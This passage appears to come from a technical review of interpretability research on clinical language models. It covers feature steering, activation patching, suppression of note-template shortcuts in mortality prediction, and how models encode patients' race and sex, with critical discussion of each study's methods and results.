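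The concepts also differ in breadth. A feature that fires on nearly every medical case can help a model recognise the subject, but it does not distinguish between the four levels of urgency, so it is unlikely to dominate the final choice. A chapter direction is more specific and fits its task exactly, since the answer is the chapter itself. The hazard direction of Basu and colleagues covers overdoses, obstetric emergencies and breaches of privacy, so steering with it is less likely to help in every case.

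A feature that responds clearly to a disease is not necessarily the one that best prevents errors about it. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) avoids this mismatch by selecting features based on tests of how they change particular types of clinical error. It steers models that write reports on medical images.

The effect of a push also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the right chapter varied by only 0.022 between the weakest and strongest pushes near the layer with the highest AUC, but by 0.283 at some other layers with almost the same AUC. Pushes worked best at roughly 60 to 85% of the network's depth in the Qwen-family models. Basu and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder halfway through the network, while their more successful shifts were at about 80%. In the Gemma models, the best layers were all in the first quarter, though most of the effects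 were very small.

The size of a push has to be judged relative to the activations it changes. At the layers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for free-text steering, the typical difference between chapters, measured as the length of a chapter direction, was 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 667 in Gemma 3 4B. The best push for Qwen on the letter task was 30, about 1.7 times that model's typical difference. The strongest push they tried on Gemma was 100, about 0.15 times the typical difference. The comparison is rough because the two tasks did not use all the same layers. The weak Gemma results may partly reflect pushes that were too small, and the Qwen results may reflect pushes larger than any the model normally encounters.

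### Steering is not a test of normal use

Steering a feature strongly can change an answer through parts of the model that the feature does not normally affect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, demonstrate this with a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Strong steering along the feature raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. In a separate test, they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, and the share changed by only 1.5 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect.

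Che and Li propose exchanging a feature's natural values between matched prompts instead. Installation copies the value from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not, and removal does the opposite. They express each result as a share of the natural difference between the prompts.

Suppose a model gives the circulatory chapter an average probability of 0.60 on heart notes and 0.10 on lung notes. The natural difference is 0.50. If installing the heart notes' value along the circulatory direction raises the lung notes to 0.35, it reproduces

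(0.35 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 50%

of the difference. If removing that value lowers the heart notes only from 0.60 to 0.55, it eliminates

(0.60 − 0.55) / 0.50 = 10%

In this invented case, the direction can produce much of the answer, but the model barely depends on it at that location.

Installation and removal also give mismatched results in real models. For a direction that separates known from unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li found that installation reproduced 89% of the natural difference in declined answers, while removal eliminated only 7%. For the corresponding direction in Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Removal can have little effect even when the model uses a feature, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. Che and Li therefore also disturb the model at an earlier point, restore only the feature and measure how much of the original behaviour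 returns.

A medical version of this test would swap the natural values of the chapter direction between heart and lung notes of similar length. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead chose the strength that worked best, so their results show that the directions influence the models, but not how much the models depend on them. Sadanandan and Behzadan came closer to a swap by resetting feature 3818 in MedGemma 4B to its value for the original question, but that feature varies with the phrasing of a question, not the patient's condition.

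## Can the features show that a model relies on the wrong cues?

A feature that a model uses to answer can still be the wrong cue. Suppose an intensive care unit has a special note template for its sickest patients. A model trained on that hospital's notes could predict deaths from the template's headings, and would fail at a hospital without the template. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) names templates and automatically imported data as sources of such shortcuts. A model can also use a patient's race or sex as a shortcut. Listing the features behind a prediction might expose a shortcut, but someone still has to recognise it as one.

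### Suppressing template features in a model that predicts deaths

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, worked with two encoders already trained on hospital notes, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. The task was to predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge summary whether the patient would die within 30 days, outside the hospital. About 1,830 of the 49,832 notes (3.7%) belonged to patients who did. The method has four steps:

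1. Train dictionaries of 8,192 features on each encoder's activations for 200,000 notes.
2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, the ten passages on which each feature fires most strongly. Gemini describes the feature, assigns it to one of seven categories and judges whether it relates to mortality.
3. Repeat this three times. Mark a feature as spurious only if all three runs call it a formatting or de-identification artefact that is unrelated to mortality.
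4. Subtract the marked features from every token's activation and train the later layers on the result.

The subtraction works as in the ICD-coding study by Wu and colleagues, but it removes all the marked features at once. The rest of the activation stays, including what the dictionary did not capture.

The marked features respond to line breaks, list markers, section headings and the placeholders that replace names in MIMIC records. The placeholders are a particularly clear shortcut, because a hospital's own records would not contain them.

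A language model therefore labels what is spurious, and no clinician checked its labels. Requiring three matching answers filters out inconsistent labels but doesn't catch an error that Gemini makes every time. The printed prompt also includes no instruction to give a category, so readers cannot tell how Gemini was supposed to identify an artefact.

The rule is also narrow, because Mu and Chen did not suppress features in the "demographic" category, one of the seven. This omission matters particularly for ClinicalBERT. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested 98 clinical sentence templates with different combinations of race and gender. It found that 65.6% of the significant associations ran against the patterns in the MIMIC-III notes used to train the model.

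### Did suppression help?

Mu and Chen compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the visible artefacts from the text. These are the results for their TopK dictionaries:

| Encoder and layer | AUC, ordinary | AUC, artefacts deleted | AUC, features suppressed | F1 at cut-off 0.5, ordinary → suppressed | F1 at tuned cut-off, ordinary → suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.27 |
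| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

The large F1 gains at a cut-off of 0.5 mostly disappear when the researchers tune the cut-off for each model on validation data, so suppression seems to have improved the scale of the risk estimates more than the ranking of patients. Across eight comparisons, some with a second type of dictionary, AUC rose significantly in four and F1 at the tuned cut-off in none.

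In a separate test on ClinicalBERT, suppressing artefact features improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. These results support the labels as a whole. A third run with randomly chosen features would show whether the improvement depends on removing artefacts or if removing almost any unimportant features would help.

Mu and Chen also applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. The AUC rose for all six versions of ClinicalBERT but for only two of six versions of Clinical-Longformer. These notes are from an earlier period and partly use other templates, but they come from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen do not present them as a test of distribution shift. The dictionaries had also been trained partly on MIMIC-III notes. The main reason to remove local habits is to help a model work at other hospitals, and whether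 suppression does this is still untested.

### What the remaining features reveal

Mu and Chen estimated how much the risk score would change without each feature, to show which ones the finished model relies on. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked the features almost exactly as actually removing them did (a correlation of 0.976). Features for palliative care and metastatic cancer raised the predicted risk, and features for walking independently lowered it, as a doctor would expect.

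Two other features look less convincing. In the longer of the paper's two lists, the feature that pushes the prediction most strongly towards death is one for a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, a reassuring finding that doctors often record in a stock phrase. The shorter list doesn't include this feature.

The second feature appears in the shorter list as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The longer list describes it as worsening or new symptoms, and the example text mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. The text sounds like standard advice on when to call the doctor after going home. If so, the feature responds to a template, but its diagnostic label makes it look like medical evidence.

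Features for stock phrases also occur in models that write reports. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* describes "template-trap" features in a radiology model. These features accompany standard phrases that the model adds regardless of what the image shows. One is active almost only in the second half of a report.

Some cues are hard to classify as legitimate or not, even for a human auditor. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) uses SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, to find and mask words that give away an upcoming discharge. Some of these words reflect legitimate planning by the care team, and the method does not fully separate them from the rest. A model may also infer a masked word from its context.

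### A race feature that also fires on cocaine

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for features that predict whether a patient is Black or white. They ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries through the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features from the middle layer. They then trained a logistic regression on each feature's highest value in a note.

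The most predictive feature in both models had a description that referred to African-American ethnicity. On its own, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. If clinicians mentioned it equally often for both groups, a feature that fired only on explicit mentions of Black patients would have an AUC of about

0.043 + 0.957 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52

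So the feature probably responds to more than racial terms, unless clinicians record race much more often for Black patients.

In the passages that activate it most strongly, the feature responds to "Black" and "African-American", and also to preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. It also responds to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

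A researcher who read only the label would miss these associations, because the label names one concept from the broader cluster that the feature covers and leaves out the most troubling part. Conversely, a feature labelled "cocaine use" could carry information about race, and a search for racial terms in the labels would not find it.

Labels written for general text can be even less accurate. One feature with the public description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, labeled as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and was actually about blood flow and dialysis. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions from clinical text.

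### Steering with the race feature

To test whether the feature affects predictions, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They also asked the models to state the patient's race. Amplifying the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Amplifying features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so a clinician reading them could not have learned what changed the answer.

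The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on 100 other cases. The feature also fires on violence and arrests, so amplifying it may add those concepts directly, without the model first representing the patient as Black and then inferring a risk of aggression. The association is harmful in either case, but the remedy could differ. If the dictionary has merged two concepts that the model represents separately, a finer dictionary might separate them.

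### Removing race in simple and realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 cases per condition and counted how many of the patients were Black, with three versions of the model or prompt:

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Prompt that warns against stereotypes | Race feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
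| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing one feature worked better than the prompt for all three conditions. But fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women, so a lower figure is not necessarily right. The edit also replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which alone could have changed the answers slightly.

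For more realistic tasks, the researchers inserted a patient's race into real hospital summaries and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of the same conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which the patient should always receive pain medication. In each task, they took the model's preference for "yes" over "no" for Black patients and subtracted its preference for otherwise identical white patients. The gap ranged from 0.15 to 0.51 in the three risk tasks. For a model that is otherwise undecided, a gap of 0.15 raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to about 54%, and 0.51 raises it to about 62%.

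The researchers then removed seven race-related features from the 2B model and nine from the 9B model. The gap fell by 0.05 (about a tenth) for fibroids and by 0.03 (about a sixth) for gestational hypertension. It did not change in the cocaine task or in either model's pain task. Removing features in five layers at once did not help either. A prompt that told the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests but over-corrected in the cocaine task.

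Ahsan and Wallace also report that removal changed the overall preference for "yes" or "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The nearly unchanged gaps are stronger evidence that the method failed, because even a successful removal could change the overall preference only slightly. For example, if the overall preference were 5 and the racial gap 0.15, removing the whole gap would change the preference by just 3%.

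One possible explanation is that an invented case depends on a simple link between a condition and a race, while a hospital summary contains many related cues. Information about race would then be spread across features for diseases, places and social circumstances, so removing the few features labelled as racial would leave most of that information in place. Removing the other features could also delete medical information.

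### Where a model encodes a patient's sex

A patient's sex seems easier to locate. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied the open chat model OLMo-7B-Instruct without using a feature dictionary. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the invented patients were women, compared with 64% of real ones.

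The researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. They took the output of an MLP block at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the last piece of the disease name. They measured the effect as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability that the model writes "Male". The score peaked at layer 18. Copying the activation at its original strength had little effect, but doubling it made every generated patient male, while the rest of the case stayed much the same.

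The activation at "prostate" in a request for a prostate cancer case had the same effect. It also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other professions. The representation of a disease can therefore include the patient's sex even when no word states it.

Information about race was more spread out across the layers. Patching had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but the researchers had to patch several neighbouring layers together to get larger effects.

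They then removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and set the patient's sex or race by patching. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for female than for male patients, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for white patients. Both differences varied considerably across four wordings of the question. Stating the patient's sex or race in the prompt gave differences of 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race, so the effects do not depend on patching alone.

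### Follow-up studies in 2026

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, extended this work to three other open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They studied single neurons instead of dictionary features, using 17,281 sentences from MIMIC-III. Some sentences state a patient's race, while others contain only indirect clues, such as a mention of a Spanish interpreter.

Explicit mentions of race and indirect cues led to partly different neurons. For Black patients, explicit mentions led to neurons associated with words such as "African" and "black", while indirect cues led to neurons associated with Haiti or the Caribbean. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was associated with "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". A search for neurons associated with the name of a race would miss many of the neurons that indirect cues led to.

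Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess a patient's race from the indirect cues. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Among the cases each model had misclassified, reversing the neurons for explicit racial terms eliminated the model's most common error, but reversing the neurons for indirect cues left some of those errors. The study did not test whether either change makes diagnoses or treatment advice fairer.

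Searching a model's features can also fail outside medicine. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering a model along a racial direction changed its mortgage decisions, but a search through dictionaries of about 16,000 features found none that concerned race. The information may have been spread over many features, or the dictionaries may have been too small.

Another approach corrects answers without identifying the cue. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries documented each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word in the prompt changed 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. Their method tracks which answer the model favours from layer to layer and, depending on the pattern, reinforces the answer, opposes it or leaves it alone. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell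 from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. Most of the inconsistency remained, and the method doesn't give auditors a list of features to inspect.

### Separating bias from noise and from biology

A model that changes its answer when a patient's gender changes may be sensitive to wording in general. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 medical exam questions. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. They also repeated an earlier study of racial bias on Q-Pain and found that neutral edits produced effects matching four of the five significant ones.

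The percentages from Sakib and colleagues need the same kind of baseline. This objection applies less to the racial gaps that Ahsan and Wallace measured, because random changes in both directions would tend to cancel out in an average. But inserting a neutral word in the same place could still shift the answers consistently in one direction.

A model that uses race, age or sex is not always relying on a shortcut. Gestational hypertension occurs only in pregnancy, so a model that ignored sex would lose relevant information. If removing a demographic feature lowers accuracy, the model may have lost a shortcut or real medical evidence.

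In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) proposes a way to distinguish shortcuts from overlap and tests it on models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The method pairs each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and similar age, so that neither attribute predicts the disease. It then removes the directions for age and sex and retrains the classifier. As a control, it does the same with directions built from shuffled ages and sexes. If removing the real directions reduces accuracy more, this suggests that they also carry signs of disease.

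On one set of retinal photographs, removing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma by up to 0.09. The loss was no longer detectable on 79 pairs matched by age, which suggests that the models had used age as a shortcut. Researchers could apply the same test to text by pairing notes from patients who have gestational hypertension with notes from patients of the same race who don't, then removing the race feature. If performance still dropped, it would mean that the feature labelled "African-American" also carries evidence about the disease.
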